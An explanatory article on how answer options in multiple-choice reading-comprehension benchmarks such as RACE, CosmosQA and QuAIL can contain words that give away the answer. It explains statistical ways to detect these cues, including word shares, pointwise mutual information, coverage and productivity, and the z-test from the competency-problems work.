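# Testing multiple-choice reading benchmarks for words that give away the answer

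## Multiple-choice reading tests and the clues their answer options can hold

A multiple-choice reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of short texts, called passages, with questions about them. Each question has a few answer options, usually four, with one of them correct. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well a computer system, now usually a language model, understands what it reads. The system receives the passage, the question and the options, and picks one option. Its score is the share of questions it gets right. Scoring needs no judgement because the system's choices are simply compared with an answer key. With four options, random guessing gives a score of about 25%.

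Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Cosmos QA*, give an example from CosmosQA, the benchmark they built from personal blogs. A blogger finds it humbling to depend on another person each morning for help with clothes, shoelaces and hair, and adds that even small tasks now take enormous effort. The question asks for a possible reason why the writer needed this help. Slightly reworded, the options are:

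- A. The writer dislikes the effort these tasks take.
- B. The writer has a physical disability.
- C. The writer is bad at doing hair.
- D. None of the above choices.

B is correct. The passage never mentions a disability, so a reader has to infer it. But someone who saw only the question and the options could also choose B, since disability is a common reason for needing help with dressing. Someone who saw only the options might rule out "none of the above", having noticed over many such items that it is seldom right.

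The last of these routes depends only on wording. If a word appears in correct options, or in incorrect ones, more often than expected by chance, a system can learn the pattern in training and use it without reading the passage or the question. The questions are how to show that a benchmark contains such words, and how strongly their presence supports the conclusion that a system can solve the benchmark without understanding the passages.

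### Who writes the options

Who wrote the answer options differs from benchmark to benchmark. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from English examinations that teachers in China had designed for students aged 12 to 18. They took the material from three public websites and discarded, among other things, every question that did not have exactly four options. That left 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages. Teachers wrote both the right and the wrong options for human candidates.

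CosmosQA, QuAIL and Possible Stories rely mainly on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For CosmosQA, a worker read a paragraph from a blog, wrote up to two questions about it, and supplied at most two correct and three incorrect answers to each. The researchers later added the "none of the above" option. For QuAIL, described in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020) asked each worker to write nine questions about a text. The form had one field for the correct answer and two for answers that were merely "plausible". The fourth option is always "not enough information to answer this question". Students edited the questions on the first 200 texts. For the other 600, the researchers replaced the students with an automatic check that accepted a worker's entry only if it contained suitable keywords.

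*Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022) reverses the usual order of writing questions before answer options. Crowdworkers first wrote alternative endings to a short story and then wrote the questions, so nobody wrote an ending to serve as a wrong answer.

### How wording comes to mark the answer

Test writers usually write some options specifically to be wrong, which is a different task from writing the right answer. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for medical teachers, notes that writers pay more attention to the correct answer than to the other options, so grammatical errors are more common in the wrong ones. In its example, the question asks what the easiest way to get an update on medical information "is", and the options are books, medical journals, guidelines, the internet and newspapers. Only "the internet"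 is singular, so a candidate who knows nothing about medical information can still choose it by matching the verb.

Educators call this skill test-wiseness. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* traces the idea to Thorndike in 1951 and quotes Millman, Bishop and Ebel's 1965 definition of it as the capacity to use the features and format of a test, or the situation of taking it, to get a high score. Words such as "always" and "never" tend to mark false statements, and the testing literature calls words that give an option away "specific determiners". Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974), in *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, included them in a test-wiseness measure that 539 pupils took twice, two years apart. Scores mostly rose, and the skill appeared to be a stable trait. Examining bodies now warn their question writers about such clues. The list from NCCPA (2021), which certifies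 physician assistants in the United States, includes the longest and most detailed option, and the one built from the terms that recur most often across the options.

Crowdsourcing makes the problem worse because many people follow one set of instructions under time pressure. The best-known evidence comes from natural language inference, a related task in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined SNLI, a dataset whose workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something, and "nobody" and "no" became strong signs of a false one. So did "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Other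 habits seem to come from the instructions, which illustrated a true sentence by turning two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of true sentences.

Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns *annotation artifacts*. The process of making a dataset leaves these patterns in it, and they make it possible to predict the label (here, correct or incorrect) without the reasoning the task calls for. A *cue* is any token or other surface feature, whatever its origin, that predicts whether an option is correct. A *token* is a word or a piece of a word, the unit into which language models split text. Artifacts and cues overlap but are not the same, since a word can go with correct answers for reasons unrelated to careless construction.

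Stock phrases are the easiest cues to trace, and one in CosmosQA is "None of the above". Huang and colleagues had workers check the questions and found 2,369 that people answered correctly but that at least one checker thought answerable without the passage or without common sense. In these questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the above", which became the right answer. To keep the phrase from always being right, they also put it in place of a wrong option in 70% of the 33,219 remaining questions. The phrase therefore appears in roughly 25,600 questions and is correct in about 9% of them, compared with the 25% expected of an uninformative phrase, so a test-taker can do better than random guessing by avoiding it.

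QuAIL's fixed option has the same property by design. It is correct only for unanswerable questions, which are one of the nine question types. Someone who ignored it and guessed at random among the other three options would be right on about 30% of questions instead of 25%.

Teachers also use stock phrases when they write answer options. Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, took 8,372 options from RACE and showed them to RACE-trained models alongside the real options of other questions. The models preferred options like "all the above" to all four real options in about 80% of questions. This result measures the models' preferences, not how often such options are correct in RACE. But the models' preferences before training on RACE did not resemble those afterwards, so the later preferences probably came from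 the RACE data.

Question writers can counter their own habits by following set rules for wrong options. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) requires three types of wrong option for each question. One expresses a misreading of the crucial text, another draws on an irrelevant part of the passage, and the third is plausible but has no support in the passage. The guidelines also call for options of comparable length.

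### Cues in the options, in the match with the passage, and in the order

A word such as "never" is in the option itself, so a system can use it without seeing the passage. Other cues exist only in the relation between two parts of an item. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) shows a geology question that repeats most of a sentence in the passage. A program that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question will find the answer, "the key bed", without understanding what a geological fault is. In multiple-choice tests, the corresponding cue is an option that shares many words with the passage.

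The CosmosQA researchers tried to prevent this by recommending that workers use few words from the paragraph in correct answers and as many as possible in incorrect ones. The blog example fits this advice because its wrong options use "effort" and "hair" from the passage, while "disability" does not appear in the passage. Such advice could produce the reverse cue, where the option *least* like the passage tends to be right. A baseline program in the paper that compares each option with stretches of the passage scored 24.9%, no better than guessing. The ordinary matching cue is therefore little help in CosmosQA, but this score doesn't rule out a mild reverse cue.

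Answer patterns can also involve the position of the options, which is separate from their wording. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* reports that in Spain's 2009 entrance exam for medical specialties, the correct answer was most often option 3 or 4 of five, and that this imbalance was gone a year later. An uneven answer key is a property of the test, and shuffling the options removes it. A model may also tend to choose option A or B regardless of its content, which would show up even on a balanced test.

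### Counting words and withholding the passage

Researchers look for cues in two ways. The first is counting. The analyst splits every question into *option rows*, each containing one answer option and its label, correct or incorrect. A four-option question gives four rows, one of them correct, so RACE as a whole gives 390,748. For any token, the analyst then counts how many of the rows containing it are correct. Suppose a word occurs in 400 options of four-option questions, and 140 of those options are correct. If the word carried no information, about 100 would be. Because a row includes neither the passage nor the option's position, this method can find only cues inside the options.

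The second way is to train a model on part of the input. The researcher withholds the passage, the question, or both, and checks whether the model still beats guessing. If it does, it can answer some questions without the missing part. Gururangan and colleagues used both methods on SNLI. They used word counts to list telltale words, and they trained a simple text classifier on the worker's sentence without the caption. The classifier chose the right one of three labels 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

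Researchers gave people reading questions without the passages before they tried this with machines. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reports that college students scored well above chance this way on questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) accepted that even a carefully made test has some questions that can be answered without the passage. In their experiment with the revised SAT, reported by Education Week (1994), 350 high-school juniors without the passages scored above chance but below students who had read them.

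Counting identifies particular words but considers each one separately, so it misses clues that depend on a combination of words. A model given partial input can use combinations, length and style together, but its score does not show which of them it used. It can also draw on knowledge of the world. In the SAT experiment, college students with higher verbal scores also did better without the passages, which may reflect general verbal ability and sensible inference from the questions as much as clues in the wording.

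### Chance and false alarms

A count of flawed items means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* examined 1,682 multiple-choice items by university teachers and recorded "longest response is correct" as a flaw in 20.6% of them. If the options all differ in length, the longest would be correct by chance in 25% of four-option items and 20% of five-option items. The recorded figure is therefore about what chance would produce, unless the reviewers flagged only strikingly long answers.

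Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads. The *null hypothesis* is that the coin is fair and the result was luck. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences, and in 22 of these at least nine tosses show the same face, so the p-value is 22 in 1,024, or about 2%. This is not the probability that the coin is fair, which would also depend on how common biased coins are.

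An analyst who calls a coin biased whenever nine or more of ten tosses agree will sometimes label a fair coin biased, which is a *false alarm*. Among 1,000 fair coins, this rule would raise about 21 false alarms. That number matters when an analyst tests thousands of different words in a benchmark, as if each were a coin. The *significance level*, written α, is the probability of a false alarm that the analyst accepts for a single test.

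A low p-value also does not measure how large the bias is. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is nearly fair, but 100,000 tosses will typically give a tiny p-value, because a fair coin would rarely produce a share of heads that far from 50% over so many tosses.

For a word in an answer option, the null hypothesis is that options containing it are correct as often as options in general, which is one time in four. The invented word appears in 400 options, so about 100 of them should be correct under the null hypothesis, but 140 are.

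## Estimating how strongly a word points to a correct or incorrect option

Researchers usually measure how much a word gives away by the share of options containing it that are correct, which is 35% for the invented word. Both counts behind this share depend on what researchers treat as a word and how they decide whether an option contains it, and they have made these choices differently.

### From questions to a share

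Split into option rows, the CosmosQA question about the blogger who needs help getting dressed looks like this:

| Option row | Label |
|---|---|
| The writer dislikes the effort these tasks take. | incorrect |
| The writer has a physical disability. | correct |
| The writer is bad at doing hair. | incorrect |
| None of the above choices. | incorrect |

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, split multiple-choice questions in the same way. They look for telltale words only in the options, because all four rows from a question share the same passage. Any word from the passage would appear in one correct row and three incorrect ones, so its share of correct rows would always be exactly 25%.

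The next step is to tokenize the rows, that is, to cut their text into tokens. For each token, the analyst counts the rows that contain it (n) and the correct rows among those (c), and divides:

p̂(correct | token) = c / n

The vertical bar means "given", and the hat on the p marks an estimate from data. Of the four rows above, three contain "writer" and one of those is correct, so the word's share is 1/3. Only one row contains "disability", and it is correct, so that word's share is 1. Four rows are far too few to give a reliable estimate, so the analyst counts over the whole benchmark. For the invented word, n = 400 and c = 140, so p̂(correct | token) = 0.35.

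To interpret that figure, the analyst must compare it with the *base rate*, p0, the share expected for a token that carries no information about the answer. With k options and one correct answer, p0 is 1/k, here 0.25. Options containing the invented word are therefore correct 1.4 times as often as options in general.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues used this estimate to find "give-away" words in inference datasets (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). Gardner, Merrill and colleagues built a significance test on it (*Competency Problems*, 2021). Ashida and Sugawara then applied it to the answer options of Possible Stories, RACE, QuAIL and CosmosQA, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the labels.

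Because every row has one of these two labels, a single count serves for both:

p̂(incorrect | token) = 1 − p̂(correct | token)

Of the options containing the invented word, 65% are wrong. The word still points towards the correct answer, because 75% of all options are wrong. A word's share of options with a given label must always be compared with that label's base rate, not with one half. With only two labels, a word therefore cannot be over-represented in both correct and incorrect options. SNLI needs more counting because it has three labels, and the share of a word's sentences that are true does not determine how the rest divide between possible and false.

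### Choices that change the count

The first decision is whether to count the rows that contain a word or every occurrence of it. The first option in the table contains "the" twice if capitals are ignored. The word occurs in four rows, one of them correct, so counting rows gives 0.25. It occurs five times in total, once in the correct option, so counting occurrences gives 0.20. Huang and Zhu count only whether a word is present, whereas Gardner and colleagues count each appearance. The difference is small for words that seldom repeat within an option, but it can be larger for others. If 20 of the 140 correct options held the invented word twice, and no incorrect option did, counting occurrences would give 160 out of 420, or 0.38.

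Lower-casing also affects the counts. If capitals are kept, "The" occurs in three of the four rows, one of them correct, while "the" occurs in two rows, both incorrect. Poliak and colleagues kept capitals and found that in one inference dataset, MPE, "an" appeared mostly in true sentences (57% of 21 cases) and "An" mostly in merely possible ones (60% of 10), a difference that lower-casing would have hidden. A capital usually marks the first word of an option, so keeping capitals preserves some information about the word's position. It also splits many words into two rarer tokens.

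Punctuation can split words in the same way. A program that splits text only at spaces treats "hair." and "hair" as different tokens. Gardner and colleagues avoid this by removing punctuation before splitting the text, which turns "don't" into "dont". The NLTK tokenizer, a standard program that Poliak and colleagues used, instead produces "do" and "n't". For ARCT, a test of argument comprehension, Huang and Zhu list "not" and "n't" as separate cues, although both mark negation.

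An analyst can also count pieces of words instead of whole words. If the tokenizer splits "disability" into "dis" and "ability", the count for "ability" combines options about disabilities with options about talents. Counting pieces gives more data on rare words and comes closer to what the model receives, but the results are harder to interpret. The choice also changes the size of the vocabulary and therefore the number of tests. In the four benchmarks that Ashida and Sugawara examined, the vocabularies ranged from 3,990 to 35,762 items.

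Some cues are phrases. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) counted pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words, and found that pairs such as "will not" were informative in ARCT. Counting only single words can also make a word look like a sign of a wrong answer when the real cue is a phrase containing it. In CosmosQA, "None of the above" is correct only about 9% of the time. If "the" appeared in an equal number of other options, and the usual 25% of those were correct, only 17% of all options containing "the" would be correct.

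Rare words need a minimum count. Poliak and colleagues report only words that occur at least five times. Even so, in their list for SNLI, "opposing" has a share of 1.00 for true sentences based on 5 cases, and "Nobody" has the same share for false sentences based on 52. They therefore rank the listed words by frequency, which they consider a better guide to a word's effect on a model's score. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), which studies sentences that language models wrote for the same kind of task, sets a minimum for the share itself, counting a word as a give-away if at least 80% of the sentences containing it have one label. Several of these give-aways came straight from the instructions in the prompt, such as "sitting" and "couch" in false sentences written by the model Mistral. A minimum of 80% picks out near-certain cues,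 but it would miss the invented word, at 35%, and nearly every other mild cue in four-option questions.

The last choice is which questions to count. Benchmarks usually have a training part, from which a model learns, and a test part, on which researchers score it. Gururangan and colleagues and Ashida and Sugawara counted on the training part, which shows what a model could learn. But a learned cue raises the score only if it also holds in the test part. Huang and Zhu accept a word as a cue only if it occurs in both parts, and their "cueness score" is lower when the word's labels are distributed differently in the two.

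### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI by *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(token, y) = log [ p̂(token, y) / ( p̂(token) × p̂(y) ) ]

Here y is a label, and p̂(token, y) is the share of all rows that contain the token and have that label. Suppose the invented word comes from a benchmark of 10,000 questions, with 40,000 option rows. The word is in 1% of the rows, and 25% of the rows are correct, so if the two were unrelated, 0.25% of the rows would be correct and contain the word. The actual figure is 140 out of 40,000, or 0.35%. The ratio is 1.4, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.34. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the word and the label occur together less often than expected.

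Dividing p̂(token, y) by p̂(token) gives p̂(y | token), so the formula shortens to

PMI(token, y) = log [ p̂(y | token) / p̂(y) ]

A token's PMI with a label is the logarithm of the share from the previous sections divided by the label's base rate. Because the base rate is the same for every token and taking a logarithm preserves order, ranking tokens by their PMI with "correct" gives the same order as ranking them by p̂(correct | token). Gardner and colleagues make this point about SNLI, where the three labels are equally common.

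In four-option rows, which have three incorrect options for each correct one, PMI and p̂ give the same ranking only within one label. If half the options containing a token are correct, the token's PMI with "correct" is log(0.5/0.25), or 0.69. If none are correct, its PMI with "incorrect" is only log(1/0.75), or 0.29. A single list of both labels sorted by PMI would put the first token above the second, while sorting by p̂ would reverse their order.

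Neither ranking accounts for how much data a share is based on. A token that occurs once, in a correct option, has a share of 1 and a PMI of log 4, or 1.39, the highest value possible in a four-option benchmark. The invented word, whose share is based on 400 rows, ranks far below it. Even if no word carried any information, about a quarter of the tokens seen only once would top the list, since a quarter of options are correct.

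Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by *smoothing*, adding 100 to each count of a word with a label. A word seen once in SNLI, in a false sentence, then counts as 101 cases out of 301, almost exactly the one third expected by chance. A word with 4,000 of its 5,000 cases in false sentences drops from 80% to 77%. For option rows, however, adding 100 to both the correct and the incorrect count would pull rare words towards 50%, twice the base rate. Adding 25 correct and 75 incorrect cases would avoid this. The invented word would then drop from 0.35 to 0.33, and a word seen once, in a correct option, from 1 to 0.26.

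How much to add is still a matter of judgement, and so is any minimum count. Gardner and colleagues call such cutoffs arbitrary and prefer the z-statistic, which depends on both n and p̂.

### Whether a word can separate the options

A share calculated over all rows ignores which rows belong to the same question. A word can help a test-taker choose between a question's options only if some of them contain it and others do not. Niven and Kao defined three measures that account for this. They worked on ARCT, where each question gives a claim and a reason for it, and the system picks which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim.

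For a token t in a benchmark of N questions:

- *Applicability*, α, is the number of questions in which t occurs in one option but not in the other.
- *Productivity*, π, is the share of those questions in which the option containing t is correct: π = (applicable questions where that option is correct) / α.
- *Coverage*, ξ, is the share of all questions that are applicable: ξ = α / N.

In ARCT as a whole, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. This means that only one of the two statements contains "not" in 64% of the questions, and picking that statement is right in 61% of those questions. Niven and Kao treat a cue as useful if its productivity exceeds 1/m, where m is the number of labels to choose from, so the threshold in ARCT is 50%.

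With four options, the natural extension is to call a question applicable if exactly one option contains the token. A toy benchmark of four questions shows how the result can differ from p̂:

| Question | Options containing "the" | Rows with "the" | Correct rows with "the" | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 4 | 1 | no |
| 2 | all four | 4 | 1 | no |
| 3 | only the correct one | 1 | 1 | yes |
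| 4 | only one incorrect one | 1 | 0 | yes |

"The" occurs in ten rows, three of them correct, so p̂ is 0.30, close to the base rate of 0.25. Its applicability is 2, its productivity is 1/2 and its coverage is 1/2. In questions 1 and 2, choosing an option with "the" is the same as choosing at random. Exactly 25% of the eight rows from those questions are correct, which pulls p̂ towards the base rate. This is most likely to happen with common function words, so their p̂ can understate how useful they are in the questions where they separate the options.

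If a token never occurs in more than one option of a question, every row containing it comes from a different applicable question, so p̂ equals productivity. The extended definition misses tokens whose absence gives the answer away. If three options contain a token and the fourth is usually right, the token's applicability is still zero. This cannot happen in two-option tests, because a token missing from only one option is present in only the other.

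### The gain from following one cue

Coverage and productivity together show how much a cue is worth. Suppose a test-taker picks the option with the token in every applicable question and guesses everywhere else. Compared with guessing throughout, accuracy rises by

gain = ξ × (π − 1/k)

Suppose that in 400 of 10,000 questions, the invented word occurs in exactly one option. Its coverage is 0.04 and its productivity is 0.35, so the gain is 0.04 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The test-taker gets 140 of the 400 right instead of 100, and an expected 2,400 of the other 9,600 either way, so the score rises from 25% to 25.4%.

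The same p̂ can give a test-taker a smaller gain. If the 400 rows came from 200 questions with two options containing the word in each, and one of those two options was correct in 140 of the questions, p̂ would still be 0.35. The test-taker would have to guess between the two options and would be right in about 70 of the 200 questions, instead of the 50 expected by chance. The gain would be 20 questions, or 0.2 percentage points.

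A word that marks wrong options helps by elimination. The test-taker crosses out the option containing it and guesses among the other k − 1, which gives

gain = ξ × (1/k − π) / (k − 1)

With four options, a word that marks incorrect options helps much less than one that marks correct options, because crossing out one option still leaves three to guess from. A word that appears only in correct options adds 75 percentage points to the success rate in the questions it covers, and a word that appears only in incorrect options adds about 8. The second kind can still produce a larger overall gain if it appears in many more questions. CosmosQA's "None of the above" appears in about 72% of the questions, and crossing it out raises the success rate there from 25% to about 30%. Over the whole benchmark, that is a gain of about 3.8 percentage points, more than nine times the gain from the invented word.

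With two options, avoiding one means choosing the other, so a word that points to the incorrect option is as useful as one that points equally strongly to the correct option. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports the three measures for COPA, a two-option test of reasoning about causes and effects with 500 training questions. The token with the widest coverage is "a", which appears in only one of the options in 106 questions and is in the correct one 57.5% of the time. Choosing the option with "a" in those questions improves overall accuracy over random guessing by about 1.6 percentage points. "The" covers only 85 questions, but the option containing it is correct in 38.8% of them, so avoiding that option adds about 1.9 points.

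These figures describe only the questions they were computed from. In ARCT's training part, "not" has a productivity of 65% and a coverage of 66%, a gain of almost 10 percentage points. In the test part, Niven and Kao found a higher coverage, 77%, but a productivity of only 52%, so choosing the option with "not" adds only about 1.5 points to a test score.

A cue that applies to every question can be more useful than any single word. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested one such cue on factual exam questions. For each question, they retrieved Wikipedia passages related to the options, assigned each passage to the option closest to it in meaning, and chose the option with the most passages. This method scored up to 9.0% above random guessing without using the question itself.

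A single word seldom appears in so many questions. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that none of the five words most typical of false sentences occurred in more than 3.2% of those sentences. A model can learn hundreds of such words, but the gains from each do not simply add up, because a question may contain several of these words and they may point to different options. Poliak and colleagues counted each sentence once if it contained *at least one* word whose share for some label reached a given level. They varied the level because a lower one covers more sentences but admits less reliable words.

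## Testing whether one word's association could be chance

Even if the invented word carried no information, the share of correct options among its 400 rows would rarely be exactly 25% and could easily be 23% or 28%. Before treating 35% as meaningful, an analyst needs to know how often chance alone would produce a share that high. Calculating this requires an exact definition of "no information".

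### The competency assumption as a null hypothesis

Gardner and colleagues assume that no single token in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label. They call this the *competency assumption*, and they call tasks that satisfy it *competency problems*. In their example, the word "amazing" in a random collection of film reviews tends to appear in positive ones. But it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader judges by the whole sentence. A system that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to choose words rather than how sentences express opinions.

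For option rows, the assumption is

p(correct | token) = p0 for every token

The symbol p without a hat describes the process that produced the benchmark, not the counts in it. This equation is the test's null hypothesis. People disagree about whether every departure from it is a flaw, but the calculation is the same either way.

### A model of biased writing

Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer to see how human habits could break the assumption. The writer draws examples from a pool where the assumption holds. If an example contains a certain token and has the "wrong" label, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. The writer keeps all other examples. With film reviews, the writer would discard some of the negative reviews that contain "amazing".

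Suppose the two labels are equally common, and the writer draws 200 examples containing the token, 100 with each label. The writer keeps all 100 with the favoured label and about 100 × (1 − r) of the others. The favoured label's share is then

p = 100 / (100 + 100 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is one half when r = 0 and rises to 1 as r rises to 1. The replacements do not change the result, because the writer filters them the same way.

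The paper derives the same formula differently. Let f be the token's frequency in the pool, and P the probability that the example the writer finally keeps has both the token and the favoured label. The first draw is such an example with probability f/2. With probability fr/2, the writer discards the first draw and starts again with the same chance P. So P = f/2 + (fr/2) × P, which gives P = f / (2 − fr). The same reasoning gives (2f − fr) / (2 − fr) as the probability that the kept example contains the token at all. Dividing the first result by the second gives 1 / (2 − r), the share of kept examples containing the token that have the favoured label. Because f cancels, this share is the same for rare and common words at a given r.

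In multiple-choice questions the labels are unequal from the start. Of the rows containing an uninformative token, a share p0 are correct and 1 − p0 are incorrect. If the writer discards incorrect ones with probability r, the share of correct rows becomes

p = p0 / (p0 + (1 − p0)(1 − r)) = p0 / (1 − (1 − p0)r)

| Probability of discarding (r) | Share with two balanced labels | Share correct with four options |
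|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the invented word, p̂ = 0.35 gives r ≈ 0.38. The counts give the same figure. An unbiased pool with 140 correct options containing the word would also have 420 incorrect options containing it. The benchmark has only 260 such incorrect options, so 160 are missing, and 160/420 ≈ 0.38.

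The model simplifies how people write questions. Someone who drops a wrong option has to replace it with another wrong one, but the model's writer draws a new example whose label may differ. This barely matters for a word in 1% of options. With r = 0.38, requiring a wrong replacement would change the share from 0.350 to 0.349. Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as a rough description of the result, not of how writers think. For example, CosmosQA's researchers inserted "None of the above" by rule and discarded nothing. The phrase is correct about 9% of the time, which in the model corresponds to a writer discarding about 70% of the *correct* options containing it.

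### Why more data does not remove the bias

If writers keep discarding incorrect options with the invented word at the same rate, the expected share stays at 35% however many questions they write. More data only reduces the random variation around 35%. The variance of p̂, the square of its standard deviation, is

p(1 − p) / n

For p = 0.35 and n = 400, the standard deviation is 0.024, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.40, which corresponds to an r between 0.23 and 0.49. With 40,000 rows, the standard deviation would be 0.0024, but the estimate would only get closer to the wrong value.

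The variance formula in section 3.1 of the paper is wrong. Substituting p = 1/(2 − r) into p(1 − p) gives (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which should then be divided by n. Gardner and colleagues square it first, in both the preprint and the conference version. With r = 0, their formula gives a standard deviation of 1/(4√n), half the true value of 1/(2√n). The mistake doesn't affect their argument about more data, because the variance still shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It also doesn't affect their test, which uses the correct formula.

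A bigger benchmark makes the same writing habit easier to detect, because random variation shrinks as the benchmark grows while the bias stays the same. Gardner and colleagues plotted a random 24% of SNLI's training data and found far fewer significant tokens than in the full set, although the same workers had written both. The number of tokens a test flags therefore depends on the dataset's size as well as its writers' habits.

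Recruiting more writers changes the writing process and could help if their habits differ enough to cancel out, but it would not remove habits they all pick up from the same instructions.

### The z-statistic

The test compares the distance between p̂ and p0 with the distance that chance would typically produce:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

The denominator is the *standard error*, the standard deviation that p̂ would have if the null hypothesis were true. It therefore contains p0, not p̂. For the invented word it is √(0.25 × 0.75/400) = 0.02165, so

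z = (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.02165 = 4.62

In counts, chance would give 100 correct options with a standard deviation of 8.66, and 140 is 4.62 standard deviations above that.

If the null hypothesis is true and n is large, z follows the normal distribution, and the probability of a z of 4.62 or more is about two in a million. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only high values of z. Gardner and colleagues use a one-sided test because discarding examples with the wrong label can only raise the share of the favoured label.

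The formula is much older than its use on benchmarks. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a handbook page from the United States standards agency, applies it to silicon wafers. A factory's old method produced at most 10% defective wafers, and 26 of 200 wafers made by a new method had defects. The z-statistic is 1.41, below the 1.645 needed for significance in a one-sided test at α = 0.05. NIST adds that the new method may still be worse, but showing this would take more evidence. Likewise, a token that fails to reach significance may still be a cue.

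NIST also considers n large enough when both n × p0 and n × (1 − p0) are at least 5. With four options per row, the token must therefore appear in at least 20 rows. The invented word easily meets this threshold, but many words in a benchmark's vocabulary appear in too few rows.

### Correct and incorrect as two tails

Testing whether the invented word marks *incorrect* options requires no new calculation. The share of incorrect rows is 0.65 and its base rate is 0.75. The standard error is the same, because p0(1 − p0) does not change when p0 and 1 − p0 trade places:

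z = (0.65 − 0.75) / 0.02165 = −4.62

The two tests use the two ends, or tails, of one distribution. A high positive z for "correct" means that the token is associated with correct options, and a strongly negative z means that it is associated with incorrect ones. For example, CosmosQA's "None of the above", treated as a single token, has a z of about −58. Ashida and Sugawara report separate counts of tokens for correct and incorrect options, which in effect sorts one set of z-values by sign.

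Running both one-sided tests at α = 0.01 gives each token a 1% chance of a false alarm in each tail, or 2% in total. Keeping the total at 1% requires a z beyond 2.58 in either direction, instead of 2.33.

SNLI has three labels, so each token has three z-values. If the labels are equally common, these add up to zero, because a token that appears more often than expected under one label must appear less often than expected under the other two combined. Two of the three values can still be significantly high at once.

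### Reading the artifact plot

Gardner and colleagues display the results in a plot with one dot for each token. The horizontal axis shows how often the token occurs (n), on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows p̂. A curve marks the smallest p̂ that is significant for each n:

p̂ = p0 + z* × √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here z* is the z-value for the chosen significance level. Tokens above the curve are significant. The paper's text describes the vertical axis as the z-statistic, but the plot shows p̂. If it showed z, the threshold would be a horizontal line.

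The curve falls towards p0 as n grows because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. Four times as many rows halve the distance that a token must be from the base rate. For four-option questions, with α = 0.01 in each tail and no correction for the number of tokens, the thresholds are:

| Rows containing the token | Significant for "correct" above | Significant for "incorrect" if share correct is below |
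|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.451 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.351 | 0.149 |
| 400 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1,600 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| 10,000 | 0.260 | 0.240 |

The invented word, at n = 400 and p̂ = 0.35, lies well above the upper curve. If it had the same share but only 25 rows, it would lie well below that curve. A word with 10,000 rows and a share of 0.27 is also significant, although following it would hardly help a test-taker. Readers can judge the strength of an association from the word's height above p0, and how hard it is to explain by chance from the word's position relative to the curve.

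Medical statisticians use a very similar chart, the funnel plot, to look for hospitals or clinicians with unusual results. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, an overview of methods for national audits, describes it as a plot of each unit's observed performance against a measure of precision such as sample size. The limits narrow as the sample size grows, which gives the funnel its shape. By convention, a result outside the 5% limits is an "alert" and one outside the 0.2% limits is an "alarm".

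A dot can also represent a combination of words. Gardner and colleagues made a second plot for a grammatical problem, deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" in "we ate spaghetti with forks" belongs to the verb or to the noun. Each dot was a verb-preposition pair that occurred at least ten times. They drew the curve on this plot at z = 1.96, a far more lenient threshold than the one they used for SNLI.

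### What the test found in SNLI

SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so Gardner and colleagues set p0 to 1/3. They tested about 28,000 tokens and used the Bonferroni correction, dividing α = 0.01 by the number of tokens to limit false alarms. The formula above then gives a z* of about 4.96. At that threshold, a token that occurs 100 times must appear with the same label about 57% of the time to be significant, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

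Many tokens passed the test, including words such as "nobody", "cat" and "outdoors" that Gururangan and colleagues had already found with pointwise mutual information. But the test found many more significant tokens than a ranking by mutual information would suggest. That ranking depends only on p̂, so choosing the top of the list amounts to drawing a horizontal line across the plot. This misses frequent tokens that lie below the line but above the falling curve.

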